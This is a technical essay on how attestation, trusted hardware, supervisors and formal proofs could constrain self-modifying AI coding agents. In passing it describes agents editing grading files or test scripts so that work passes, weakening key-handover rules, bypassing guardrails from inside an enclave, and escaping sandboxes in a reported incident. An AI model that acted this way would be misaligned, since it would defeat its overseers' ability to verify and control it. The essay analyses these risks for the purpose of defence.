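On a small test board, updates took 0.6 to 0.7 seconds for states of up to 16 KB, and the service was unavailable for less than 10 milliseconds. With 1 MB of state, the update took 3.5 seconds and the service was unavailable for 2.9 seconds. A coding agent's repositories and memory would be far larger, but the agent could leave them on disk, encrypted under its data key, and transfer only the 32-byte key.

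### Going back to an older version

Suppose V1 has a bug that lets an attacker read its memory, and V2 fixes it. An attacker who controls the host can start V1 again. V1 still has the measurement b306, so the hardware gives it the key to whatever it sealed before the upgrade. Sealing to the exact measurement therefore doesn't prevent this attack, and neither does having V1 erase its keys if the attacker saved a copy of the sealed file.

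Verifiers can keep customers from sending new data to V1 by no longer accepting b306. Protecting the data already on the disk requires stopping V1 from running or making its old keys useless.

Keyfort stops V1 from running. The monitor stores each program's latest version number in memory that an attacker can't reset, and it blocks any other version from starting except during an approved update. Wilde and colleagues note that without such memory, the protection lasts only until the device restarts, because an attacker could then restore an old copy of the monitor's records.

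Harnik and colleagues use leases instead. Each enclave works only while at least *k* of the *n* administrators keep renewing its lease, which they do only if its log is complete and records no incidents. To retire V1, enough administrators would refuse to renew its lease. This relies on V1 checking its lease correctly, so it may not work if the flaw is in that check.

Replacing the data key, as Secret Network planned to do with its seed, prevents V1's copy of the old key from decrypting anything V2 encrypts later. An attacker who has the old key and copied the old encrypted files can still read them.

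An attacker can also run the current version with old data. For example, after a customer withdraws the agent's permission to deploy code, the host could restore yesterday's sealed memory, which still includes that permission. Keyfort gives each program a counter that only goes up. If the agent stored the value 41 with its sealed memory and the counter now reads 42, the agent can detect that the memory is out of date. In tests, the counter added 0.88% to 1.63% to the time needed to read or write 16 bytes of state, and less than 0.01% for 1 MB.

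The host might also run two copies of V2 with the same keys and give them different instructions. By default, Keyfort allows only one running copy of each program on a device.

Strict protection against rollback can conflict with recovery from a bad upgrade. The Consortium's guidance allows an operator to return to the old version, and Secret Network's emergency procedure needs the old enclave to export its keys again. Keyfort destroys the old enclave as soon as the new one reports success. If V2 reported success and crashed an hour later, the operator would have to release V1's code again under a higher version number, and V2 would have to work well enough to hand over its state. An agent that writes its own releases will presumably produce some that fail this way. Its operator might therefore prefer to keep a sealed backup that a quorum can open, although that backup would be another route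 to the keys.

### Why one lax version is enough

V2's customers want to know that only approved versions have ever held the data key. They can argue for this by induction, showing that it was true at the start and that each step keeps it true.

- **Start:** V0 created the key inside its TEE, and the customers reviewed V0. So only an approved version has held the key.
- **Step:** If only approved versions have held the key up to version *n*, and version *n* gives it only to an approved version, then the same is true up to version *n* + 1.

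Version *n* passes the guarantee to its successor only if it enforces the handover rule, so V2 inherits the guarantee only if V0 and V1 both enforced the rule. An attestation quote identifies version *n*'s code but doesn't show that the code enforces the rule, and an approval shows this only if the approver checked for it.

Suppose the agent notices that waiting for approval slows restarts, and writes V1 to accept any successor on the same host. The reviewer misses the change and approves V1's measurement, b306. The operator then starts its own program, with the measurement e0e0, and gets the keys from V1. Later the agent writes V2, with the measurement 41d9, and restores the strict rule. V2's code is sound, its quote is valid, and its history lists 7c1e, b306 and 41d9, all approved. The history omits e0e0 because V2 did not receive its keys from that program. A customer who examined only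 V2 would find nothing wrong, but the operator can read the customer's code and sign answers in the agent's name.

V2 can't undo the leak, but it can protect later work by creating new keys and encrypting everything again. The customers still need a reason to accept the new identity key. A signature made with the old key is no longer enough, because the operator could make one too. The customers would have to restart the induction from a fresh review of V2.

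The risk of a flawed handover grows with the number of versions. If each version had an independent 1% chance of containing an unnoticed flaw in its handover code, the chance that 80 versions in a row were all sound would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. The 1% is invented, but 80 is the number of iterations that Darwin Gödel Machine ran in about two weeks. A human team that released four versions a year would take 20 years to release 80.

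Castes and Bugnion avoid this problem by assuming that the published software contains no backdoor or directly exploitable bug. That is reasonable for an editor with a reputation to lose, but harder to justify for code that an agent has just written.

The handover code could instead sit outside the part that the agent can edit and stay the same in every version. Dauterman and colleagues' framework and Keyfort's monitor both do some of this. A lax V1 could not make Keyfort's monitor start an unapproved successor. But V1 would still have its keys in memory and could send them to the operator without any formal handover. To prevent this, the fixed part would have to use the keys on the agent's behalf and never reveal them.

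### Who approves a successor that the AI system wrote?

All of these designs assume that whoever approves a new version is independent of the old one. This may not be true when the old version is an AI agent that wrote the new one.

V0 could let its own model approve V1, passing its keys to any successor the model judged to be good. Customers could not tell from V0's scaffold which successors the model would accept. Something as ordinary as a hidden instruction in a customer's repository might also mislead the model. A test score would be more predictable than the model's judgment, though a test of bug fixing doesn't check the handover rule. A proof that V1 meets a specification would be better still, if someone could write the specification.

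A publisher's signature has the same weakness if the agent can use the signing key. Many software teams sign releases automatically once the tests pass, and a team might well connect a coding agent to such a system. Suppose V0 sealed its data to the publisher's key. The agent could then write any program, have it signed and run it on the same machine, and the hardware would give that program the sealing key. The agent wouldn't need to steal the signing key, because a secure signing device signs whatever an authorised caller submits. The signature would be valid, but it would only show that the agent, or someone controlling it, had requested it.

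A committee can fail similarly if several administrators in a *k*-of-*n* scheme let copies of the same agent handle their approvals, because it then has fewer independent members than it appears to have. Transparency logs are less vulnerable, because an entry is accurate no matter who wrote the code. But a log only helps if someone reads the code behind the entries and can object.

A person could hold the signing key on a machine that the agent can't reach. The signature would then show that this person agreed to the release, but not that they understood it. At six releases a day, they would probably stop reading closely. It might be better for the agent to release its changes together once a week. The reviewer would then have one larger change to examine, and fewer handovers would mean fewer chances for a lax version to enter the chain. The agent would have to wait up to a week to use its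 own improvements. Secret Network's double requirement would add another safeguard, since an agent that gained use of the publisher's key would still need a separate group's approval.

### Identity as lineage

If V2 has a different scaffold, skills and perhaps model from V0, it is a different program for attestation, and it is not obvious why anyone should treat it as the same agent. Zhao and Zhao (2026) propose in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that an agent's identity over time depends on its lineage, the recorded chain of versions and approvals, and not on whether it stays the same. Others would base identity on a contract that every version has to keep.

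Zhao and Zhao divide an agent at time *t* into three lasting parts,

*P_t* = (*I_t*, *M_t*, *B_t*)

where *I* is its installed identity, such as its name, relationships and values, *M* is its memory and unfinished work, and *B* is its "body", the versioned code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the program that runs it, the server and the chat service are replaceable. An agent can therefore change its model and remain the same agent, as long as the lasting parts continue from their earlier versions and someone with the authority to do so has approved the transition.

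They list six conditions for a valid move to a new model or machine:

- The identity and its recorded lineage carry over.
- The memory continues from the old memory and does not silently reset.
- The body stays the same unless someone has separately authorised a change.
- At most one cooperating copy has the authority to act as the agent.
- Any gain or loss of abilities is visible.
- Labels such as the new server's name do not overwrite the agent's own identity.

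The condition on authority deals with copying. Two copies of an agent's files have the same name and memories, and both will answer questions about their past correctly. Zhao and Zhao therefore keep authority separate from memory. Before a move, the old copy stops work and the system increases a generation number. The new copy takes over under the higher number, and the software rejects any action under an old number. By default, people outside the agent decide on deployment, the release of secrets and the promotion of a new version.

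Zhao and Zhao used their own agent software, Enoch, to test whether an agent keeps its identity when its computer or supporting software changes. One established agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and later from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory, body version and 22 old task records survived. In a separate supervised study, five round trips between two systems all succeeded at the first attempt, and the old copies would not restart. The tests used simple tasks, and none combined a move with a change to the agent's body, as happens when V0 hands over to V1. They therefore don't show that lineage survives self-modification.

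Zhao and Zhao say that their guarantees do not cover a detached or malicious copy with working credentials, because services such as Slack do not check Enoch's generation numbers. Keeping the agent's credentials only inside a TEE, sealed to an approved version, could narrow this gap. Someone who copied the agent's files to another server would then get its name and perhaps its memories, but could not act as the agent. If a version with lax controls had already released the credentials, Slack and every other outside service would have to revoke them.

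## Is it enough to attest a fixed program that supervises the changing one?

Reviewing every successor of the coding agent takes a lot of work, and one careless approval can expose the keys. A customer could instead attest a *measured supervisor*, a small, fixed program that starts the agent and stands between it and the outside world. The agent can then rewrite itself any number of times, because the customer is trusting the supervisor rather than the agent's code.

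With the coding agent, it could work like this:

1. The hardware measures the supervisor and its rules before they take effect.
2. The supervisor creates the data key and the identity key, and starts the agent in a sandbox with no network connection.
3. A customer checks a quote for the supervisor and sends a repository.
4. The agent works on the repository and edits its own scripts, skills and prompts as it goes.
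5. To fetch a web page, call an outside tool or deliver a fix, the agent has to ask the supervisor. The supervisor checks the request against its rules and either carries it out or refuses.
6. The supervisor signs each delivered fix with the identity key, which the agent never sees.

The customer can use the same reference value even if the agent goes through 80 versions in two weeks. The supervisor will sometimes need repairs, and each repair raises the handover problem again, but people can review a few repairs a year.

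### What the design depends on

The agent must not be able to alter the supervisor or read its keys, so the two need the same separation as an agent and its measuring code. A supervisor is harder to protect than a program that only computes hashes, because it has to interpret requests the agent writes, and a bug in the code that interprets them could give the agent control.

Every outward action must pass through the supervisor. A forgotten network connection or a cloud password in the agent's files would give the agent a way around it. Permitted channels can leak too. If the agent is allowed to search the web, it can put a line of a customer's code into a search query, and the supervisor would have to notice this.

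The rules must also cover the actions that matter, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet. A rule that lets the agent deliver fixes also lets it deliver untested ones. The supervisor could prevent this by running the customer's tests itself, on a clean copy of the repository, and delivering only fixes that pass. Then it wouldn't matter whether the agent had edited run_tests.py. This rule would help the customer more than a hash of every script the agent writes. But tests rarely reveal a hidden backdoor, and it is hard to think of a short rule that would. A supervisor that has to make such judgments needs much more code or its own model, and either makes it harder to review.

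Attesting the supervisor matters because someone could otherwise replace it. Current defences for AI agents run entirely in software, and Haddadi (2026) warns that an adversary with enough privileges, such as a compromised cloud operator, can bypass them silently. According to the project page for *cMCP*, an open-source gateway for agents' tool calls, an ordinary policy checker can't guarantee that the policy on disk is the one that ran. cMCP runs inside a TEE, and the hardware evidence includes a hash of its policy. The gateway allows each call, blocks it or removes part of it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation says the hardware evidence reduces the number of parties a customer has to trust, though not to zero.

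### A guardrail around an unmeasured agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a working supervisor for cases where a developer advertises a safety filter, or guardrail, but skips it or runs a weakened version. Users can't check by inspecting the agent, because the developer wants to keep its prompts secret.

The researchers, from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are protected environments. Their agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can use tools and reply to people on services such as Telegram. The measured image contains a small Linux system, the guardrail and a start-up script. The script restricts network access, starts a proxy and then loads the developer's private agent, which the hardware does not measure. OpenClaw can reach its language model, GPT-5.1, only through the proxy,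 which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and replies.

A user can ask the Telegram bot for a quote, which contains the image's measurement and a hash of the reply. The general design also includes the question in the hash, but the Telegram bot leaves it out. If the reply were "No", the user could show a third party that the guardrail had checked it, but not which question it answered.

To test the verification, the researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the quote in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials show that the system checks hashes and signatures properly, but none of them included an agent attacking the guardrail from inside the enclave.

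They also compared running times with those on an ordinary server:

| Task | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Reply to a message from the safety dataset | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Reply to a factual question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, although these four figures average about 30%. The times also varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough. Producing a quote took about 98 ms and checking one about 5 ms. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, which a business can afford but is a lot for a hobbyist's chatbot. That is 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw, mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory.

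A valid quote shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail can be wrong. In tests, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Users need the guardrail's source code to compute its measurement, so a malicious developer can also study the code and practise getting past it. The researchers say nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

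The prototype also called Llama Guard through an outside company's service, so the measurement doesn't cover the filter model. The measured code can check that it has reached the right service, but users have to trust the company to run the right model.

A more serious problem for a self-modifying agent is that it runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. The paper warns that an unmeasured agent able to execute arbitrary commands there could bypass the guardrail. In the prototype, a small server inside the enclave obtains a quote for whatever text it receives. An agent with a shell could probably send this server a reply that the guardrail had never checked, and the resulting quote would pass verification.

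The researchers suggest letting developers load only prompts and other material that can't execute. This would suit a chatbot, but the coding agent has to write and run programs, so it would need a separate sandbox, with the guardrail and the quote server outside the sandbox.

### Permissions that learning cannot widen

A guardrail like Llama Guard judges text, but a coding agent can cause damage with a command that looks harmless. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues propose a supervisor that judges each action by its effects, such as which files it changes or what it spends. They intend it for robots, though most of their tests use software tasks.

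They start with a *boundary contract*, which states what the agent is for, what it may not do, which capabilities it has and who may change these terms. The agent's identity is a hash of this contract. It can learn, add skills and have its weights updated without changing the hash, provided it stays within the contract. Any new permission requires the operator's signature and produces a new hash, which goes on a public record. If the coding agent's contract allowed it to edit source code and run tests, it could write a hundred new test scripts by itself, but it would need a signature to use a web browser.

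Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, the accompanying technical report, define the supervisor's rule formally. In simplified notation, it is

allow action *a* only if *E*(*a*) ⊆ *C*

where *E*(*a*) is the supervisor's estimate of every effect the action might have, and *C* is the set of effects the operator has authorised. The estimate has to include the combined effects of several steps. The agent might be allowed to read a password and to send messages, but not to send the password in a message, so the supervisor has to track where the data goes.

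They assume that nothing the agent learns can write to the contract, the store of signatures or the supervisor's code. They then prove that

P(the agent ever exceeds its authority) ≤ *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + *δ*₃

where *δ*₁ is the probability that the supervisor underestimates an action's effects at some point in the run, *δ*₂ is the probability that something bypasses the supervisor, and *δ*₃ is the probability that someone defeats the cryptography. No term depends on whether the agent has learned sensible rules for itself.

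The theorem lists the ways the design can fail but does not show that any of them is unlikely. Qin and colleagues also argue that the problem no longer grows with the agent's competence. This seems too optimistic, because a more capable agent would presumably be better at finding actions the supervisor misjudges.

One test compared four versions of the monitor, the part of the supervisor that estimates an action's effects, on 32 disguised attempts at forbidden actions. The version that identified actions by name let through 75% of them. Two stronger designs let through 50% and 25%, and one that traced what each action touched as it ran let through none.

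The last result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the 32 attempts were only eight techniques, chosen by the researchers themselves, each used against four kinds of target. The tracer also tracked only files opened within a single process. A coding agent constantly starts other programs, such as compilers and test runners, so the tracer would have to follow those as well. Qin and colleagues think an extended version could do this, but they claim reliable monitoring only for restricted sets of actions, since no method can work out the effects of every possible program.

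In another experiment, closer to the coding agent's work, two small open models had to repair faulty code while repeatedly receiving messages that it still failed its check. On each model's hardest task, the unsupervised agent edited the file used to grade it in all 12 runs. The supervisor blocked every such edit. Neither model solved its hardest task with or without supervision, but on another task one model found the proper fix in all 12 supervised runs and 9 of 12 unsupervised runs.

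The same rule would stop the coding agent from changing a customer's test files, but it might not stop the edit to run_tests.py, because that script is one of the agent's own tools, which the contract lets it improve. To prevent that edit, the operator would have to list the script as protected. Even then, the agent could write and use another script that skips slow tests, unless the supervisor ran the tests itself.

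The contract's hash is also not evidence that anything enforces the contract. An operator could publish the hash of a strict contract and run the agent without a supervisor. To rule this out, the hardware would have to measure the supervisor's code and the contract together, and the customer would have to check both. The operator also holds the key needed to widen the contract. A customer who distrusts the operator can't prevent a change but could notice the new hash and stop sending work. Qin and colleagues admit that an operator who must sign too often may stop paying attention. They suggest a lighter form of approval for routine changes within limits agreed in advance.

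Qin and colleagues built the systems they describe and ask readers to weigh their examples with that in mind. Their robot software, AEROS, implements the transitions in an agent's working life, such as learning, upgrades and rollback, but they tested the tracer separately. They know of no demonstration that takes one agent through its whole working life under such a contract.

### Teaching or testing the agent instead

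A supervisor would matter less if the agent could learn its limits reliably. In the technical report, Qin and colleagues had small open models work out a general rule from records of refused actions, then tested them on new decisions. With this rule, the strongest of the models chose a forbidden action in 11% of cases, compared with 86% without any guidance. But it also needlessly avoided 26% of permitted actions, so it had mostly become more cautious. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no mistakes with or without guidance. That is reassuring for easy cases, but because these models didn't need the guidance, the test can't show whether they would follow an operator's rule that differed from their usual judgment.

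Qin and colleagues also tried to detect a replaced model from its behavior. They gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 24 multiple-choice questions about what an agent should do, and repeated the test three times. The two models' answers were identical every time, so the test would not have detected a supplier switching one for the other.

The test was too easy to support a broad conclusion. The correct answer was always option A, and both models always chose it. Zhou's comparison of the exact wording of models' answers distinguished models much better. But Qin and colleagues are right that any fixed set of questions can miss a replacement that happens to give the same answers.

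### What does an identity hash show if it never changes?

*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a stable identity to software upgrades. Companies often introduce a new version through a *canary deployment*, giving it a small share of the work while engineers watch for problems. Existing tools normally give the new version a new cryptographic identity. For a robot with a safety certificate, this could mean repeating the certification for every upgrade. If a million robots each had one upgrade a week, certifiers, insurers and regulators would have to record a million new identities a week.

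ICAN-Deploy avoids this by leaving version numbers out of the hash:

identity = SHA-256(prompt ‖ environment rules ‖ policy ‖ capability names ‖ persona ‖ runtime version)

Most of these inputs are themselves hashes. If a robot's "grasp" capability goes from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, the identity stays the same because the capability's name is still "grasp". Adding a capability with a new name changes the identity, as does editing the persona or the policy.

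In 100 simulated upgrades of a robot arm, the identity never changed. When the researchers put the version numbers into the hash instead, every upgrade produced three identities: one before the trial, one during it and one after the new version took over. They also caused 50 crashes during upgrades, and the system returned to the old version each time.

The hash predictably stayed constant, since the researchers had excluded the parts that were changing. They acknowledge this, noting that a tautology confirmed several times is still a tautology. The crash tests are more informative, because they show that a failed upgrade didn't leave the new version in use.

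A verifier that sees only the identity learns the agent's instructions and policy, the names of its capabilities and a version label for the software that runs them, but nothing about the code behind those names. Qin and colleagues give the example of a much later version of "grasp" that applies more force. The capability's name and the agent's identity would be the same, but the robot might crush what it picked up. They rely on other checks to catch this, including a contract for each capability.

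If the coding agent listed "run tests" as a capability, the version that skips slow tests would have the same identity as the original, and the edit would count as a routine upgrade. A hash like this is useful as a name that lets auditors find all of an agent's records. A customer deciding whether to send code also needs hashes of the current versions, or a supervisor that makes the versions less important.

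Uptane, an update system for cars, takes the opposite approach and changes the signed identity with every update. Qin and colleagues consider this reasonable for cars, which need updates less often than robots that are constantly retrained. But frequent changes also give a customer reason to want more information about each one. An agent could have both a stable name and a signed list of its versions, and ICAN-Deploy's audit log already provides part of this.

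### What is in a TRACE record?

A customer also needs evidence of what the supervisor did. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would host TRACE, an open format for such evidence. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, contributed the format after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The project page describes version 0.1 as a preview that may change.

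The example on the *TRACE* page is a single signed record for an agent that processes payments. It contains:

- the model's name, version and a hash of its weights
- the type of TEE and the measurement of the software inside
- a hash of the policy, and whether the system was enforcing it
- the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the list of tool calls, and the number of calls
- evidence of how someone built the software
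- a verifier's verdict
- a link to an entry in a transparency log, and a public key

cMCP is the reference implementation, so the policy in the record can be the one that a measured gateway applies to each tool call. A customer could check that the approved policy was in force and that nobody had shortened the list of calls afterward. To learn what the agent actually did, the customer would also need the list itself, because the record contains only its hash.

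The example has no field for scripts, skills or memory that the agent has rewritten, so an edit to run_tests.py would not appear in it. It does include a hash of the model's weights, but a customer can't compute that hash independently. The model it names is one of Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are not public.

The record also doesn't show that the policy was good, since a policy that let the payments agent send any amount to anyone would still have a valid hash.

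TRACE can prove at most what an agent did through the attested gateway, although OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, expects it to let companies prove what their agents did (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). OPAQUE cites the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, and argues that a written policy or sandbox setting doesn't prove which controls stayed in force. A TRACE record could help prove this, but an agent that has escaped its sandbox no longer has to send its requests through the gateway. The record could then be genuine and list every call through the gateway, but omit everything the agent did by another route.

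## Can attestation show what the new code will do?

A measured supervisor limits what the coding agent can do, whatever code the agent has written. A customer may also want to know about the code itself, such as whether it can leak a repository or whether run_tests.py still runs every test. *Property attestation* aims to show that software has a stated property rather than a stated hash.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed an early form of this in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004). To attest how a program behaves, they proposed measuring a trusted virtual machine of the kind that runs Java programs, as distinct from the protected virtual machines that cloud companies rent out. A Java-style virtual machine can inspect the code it runs, check a property and report the result to the distant party. If the program changes, it can check the new version, and the distant party still relies on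 the same measured virtual machine.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler form, in which the verifier asks a trusted authority for a list of measurements that correspond to software with the property, then checks whether the machine's measurement is on it. This is convenient for the verifier, but the authority still has to judge every version, so an agent that writes six versions a day needs an automatic check.

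Such a check also needs a precise statement of the property. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that should stop at stop signs. Trusted hardware can show that the car's program computed a decision from the camera's video, but not that the program reflects what the driver wanted. Property attestation can narrow this gap only as far as someone can write down what the driver wanted.

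### What an automatic checker can decide

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a program that can read any new version of the agent and correctly report whether that version will ever leak a customer's code. The theorem concerns what programs do, not how their text is written. If some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no procedure can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has that behavior.

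No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will leak the customer's code. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then sends the customer's code to a stranger. The new program leaks the code if and only if P finishes, so checking it for leaks would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

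The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a loader doesn't have to be right about every program. It can reject any program whose safety it can't establish, including many that are safe. It can also have the program's author supply a formal proof of safety, so that it only has to check the proof. George Necula developed this idea, called *proof-carrying code*, in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, an established proof system, takes only 300 lines of Python.

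Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. For example, a loader can read the code to determine whether a safety check precedes every instruction that writes to memory.

### A loader that checks private code

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Confidential Attestation*, built a loader of this kind for SGX. It is for a customer who wants to run a company's program on private data when the company won't reveal the program. The customer can't compute a reference value for secret code. The hardware therefore measures a public loader, and the loader checks the secret program:

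1. The company compiles the program with a modified compiler, which inserts a short check around each risky instruction. It also lists the permitted destinations of jumps whose targets the program works out as it runs.
2. The customer checks a quote for the loader. The company can do the same before it sends the compiled program through an encrypted channel.
3. The loader decrypts the program and places it in the enclave's memory.
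4. The loader reads the machine code from its first instruction and follows every permitted jump. It confirms that every risky instruction has its check and that no jump can skip one.
5. If a check is missing, the loader rejects the program. Otherwise, it replaces placeholders in the checks with the enclave's real memory limits and starts the program.
6. While the program runs, the inserted checks stop it if it attempts a forbidden write or jump.

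Nobody has to trust the company's compiler, because the loader would detect a missing check. The checks and the list of destinations serve as the proof. Liu and colleagues avoided conventional formal proofs because these can be 1,000 times as long as the code, and SGX enclaves then had about 96 MB of physical memory to share. Their loader has fewer than 2,000 lines of its own code, plus some libraries.

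The system enforces seven rules:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P0 | The program communicates only through approved, encrypted channels, with a limit on its output if the customer wants one |
| P1 | It never writes to memory outside the enclave |
| P2 | It can't leak data by moving its stack, the memory that holds its temporary values |
| P3 | It can't alter the loader's critical data |
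| P4 | It can't change its own code or bring in more code while running |
| P5 | It jumps and returns only to permitted places |
| P6 | It stops if the operating system interrupts it suspiciously often, which some spying techniques require |

P0 can be very strict. For example, if a drug company searches a hospital's records for possible trial participants, the hospital can limit the answer to a single bit that indicates whether any suitable patients exist.

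P1 to P5 added between 0.3% and 25% to the running time of ten standard test programs. With P6 as well, the increase was between 5.4% and 39.8%. The paper's abstract gives a maximum overhead of 23%, which doesn't match these results. An average customer would probably accept either figure to use a program whose code they aren't allowed to see.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that the program computes the right answer. Their loader would accept tax software that adds numbers wrongly, as long as it keeps them inside the enclave. It would also accept a test runner that skips slow tests.

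P4 is awkward for a self-modifying agent, because an agent in compiled code couldn't rewrite itself in place and would have to submit each new version to the loader. The old version's result wouldn't carry over, but the loader would repeat the check automatically, so the customer wouldn't have to do anything.

Python scripts would probably be handled differently, though Liu and colleagues tested programs compiled to machine code. The loader would check the Python interpreter, and the inserted checks would keep restricting the interpreter's memory writes whichever script it ran. The coding agent could then rewrite its scripts repeatedly without another check by the loader, but it would have to go through the loader again to start a compiler or a newly compiled test program. For a service of this type, Liu and colleagues also allow communication only with the data's owner, so the agent couldn't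 read the web.

### Updates that meet a fixed specification

The memory rules are the same for every program, but to ensure that a program gives the right answer, someone has to specify what that answer is. *Trust and Verify* (Birgersson, Artho and Balliu) describes TRUVALT, a system from Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Its users approve a formal specification once, and the developer can then change the code without asking them again.

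The enclave's measurement covers a main program, the specifications and a copy of Dafny, a tool that tries to prove that code meets its specification. TRUVALT treats the developer's code as data, so the measurement doesn't include it. When the developer sends a new version, the main program combines it with the fixed specification and runs Dafny. If Dafny finds a proof, it translates the code into Python, and the enclave seals the result for later use. Otherwise, the old version stays in service.

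The measurement is the same after every update. When the coding agent edited its scripts silently, the customer could learn nothing about the edit from an unchanged measurement. In TRUVALT, users can learn from it that the new code has passed the same check as the old code, because the measured program runs only code that passes it.

The specification for sorting a list requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input. Birgersson and colleagues deployed one sorting method and then replaced it with another, and TRUVALT accepted both. They also tested a function that reports a sensor reading only if more than half of the sensors agree. When they changed "more than half" to "at least half", a difference of one character, Dafny rejected the update.

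In the enclave, Dafny verified 747 of 771 files from a public collection. Verifying a typical file took about 174 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds outside. Birgersson and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because updates should be rare. The translated programs ran about 50% slower in the enclave than outside.

The guarantee covers only what the specification states, and the specifications in two of the paper's own examples leave out an important requirement. One example lets rival taxi companies count the cars in a zone without revealing where any single car is. Its specification requires the result to be either 0 or more than 100, but doesn't require it to be a count. If the input lists each taxi's zone number, a hostile developer could write a function that returns 1,000 plus the first taxi's zone number (or 0 if that number is negative). Dafny should accept this function, which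 would reveal where the first taxi is. The sensor specification has a similar gap, since a function that always reported an error would satisfy it.

These gaps also weaken the paper's argument about rollback. TRUVALT doesn't stop the host from restoring an older version of the code. Birgersson and colleagues argue that this could affect only performance, because the older version also met the specification. But if a developer had replaced a leaky taxi counter with a sound one, the host could restore the leaky one. Birgersson and colleagues also assume that someone filters the developer's submissions for malicious statements before Dafny processes them, and they leave the filter for others to build.

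A useful specification seems possible for run_tests.py. It could require the script to report success only if every test on the customer's list ran and passed. Dafny would then reject a version that skipped slow tests and could accept one that ran them in parallel. The agent would have to supply a new proof with each version. Each check would take a few minutes, a short delay for an agent that produces a version every four hours. It is much harder to write a formal condition for "this fix contains no backdoor", or for a note in the skills folder with advice for a language model on how to approach a bug.

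### Proof before self-modification

The *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, also requires proof before it accepts new code. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its environment, its own code and its goal. While it runs, one part searches for proofs about possible changes. The machine switches to a new program only after proving that the switch serves its goal better than continuing to search. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead, because it is rarely possible to prove that a change to a coding agent will help.

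TRUVALT checks every version with the same fixed program, whereas each version of a Gödel machine checks the next. The Gödel machine's approach leads to a problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013.

Suppose V0 takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to V1, which follows the same rule. V0 can't examine all of V1's future actions one by one, so it needs a general argument:

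- V1 will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
- If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
- Therefore, all of V1's actions will be safe.

V0 has to prove the middle statement in T, and it can't. Let φ be the claim that a certain action is safe, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". The middle statement is then □φ → φ. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that for any T that includes ordinary arithmetic,

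if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

If T proved the middle statement for every action, it would therefore also prove that every action is safe, so its proofs would not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

V0 can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary mathematics, and let each later system T₁, T₂ and so on add the assumption that the proofs of the one before it are correct. A version that uses T₈₀ can approve one that uses T₇₉, which can approve one that uses T₇₈. After 80 handovers, the version that uses T₀ can't approve another that uses T₀. Each successor also has slightly less reasoning power than its predecessor, although a self-improving system is meant to become more capable.

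The obstacle doesn't apply to memory safety. To approve V1, Liu and colleagues' loader needs to establish only that V1's writes stay inside the enclave. The inserted checks ensure this however V1 decides what to write, so approval doesn't depend on V1's own proofs being correct. The same loader, rather than V1, also approves V2. People can check once, with ordinary mathematics, that any code the loader accepts will obey the memory rules. The same reasoning works for TRUVALT and a sorting function.

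The obstacle would return if the agent could replace the checker with one that accepted anything provable in an equally strong system. A fixed checker prevents this, but then the agent can't improve it, and customers get guarantees only about properties that people specified at the start.

### Test scores for weights

Formal proofs don't yet work for the weights of a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro want processors that refuse to run any code without a proof that it meets safety rules, but they consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. They propose using neural networks to discover algorithms, then rewriting those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs. This approach would suit attestation very well if someone could extract everything a model uses to fix a bug and express it as ordinary code.

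Tegmark and Omohundro argue correctly that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible, but a proof covers only what has been specified. For instance, they say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. An agent that found a valid password in a customer's repository could use it without violating this specification.

A hash of the weights proves nothing about the model's conduct. The usual evidence about conduct is a test score, and the customer needs to know that the score belongs to the model in use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, provide this link even when the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret. Their method has three stages:

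1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, a TEE makes a compressed copy and signs the hashes of both versions.
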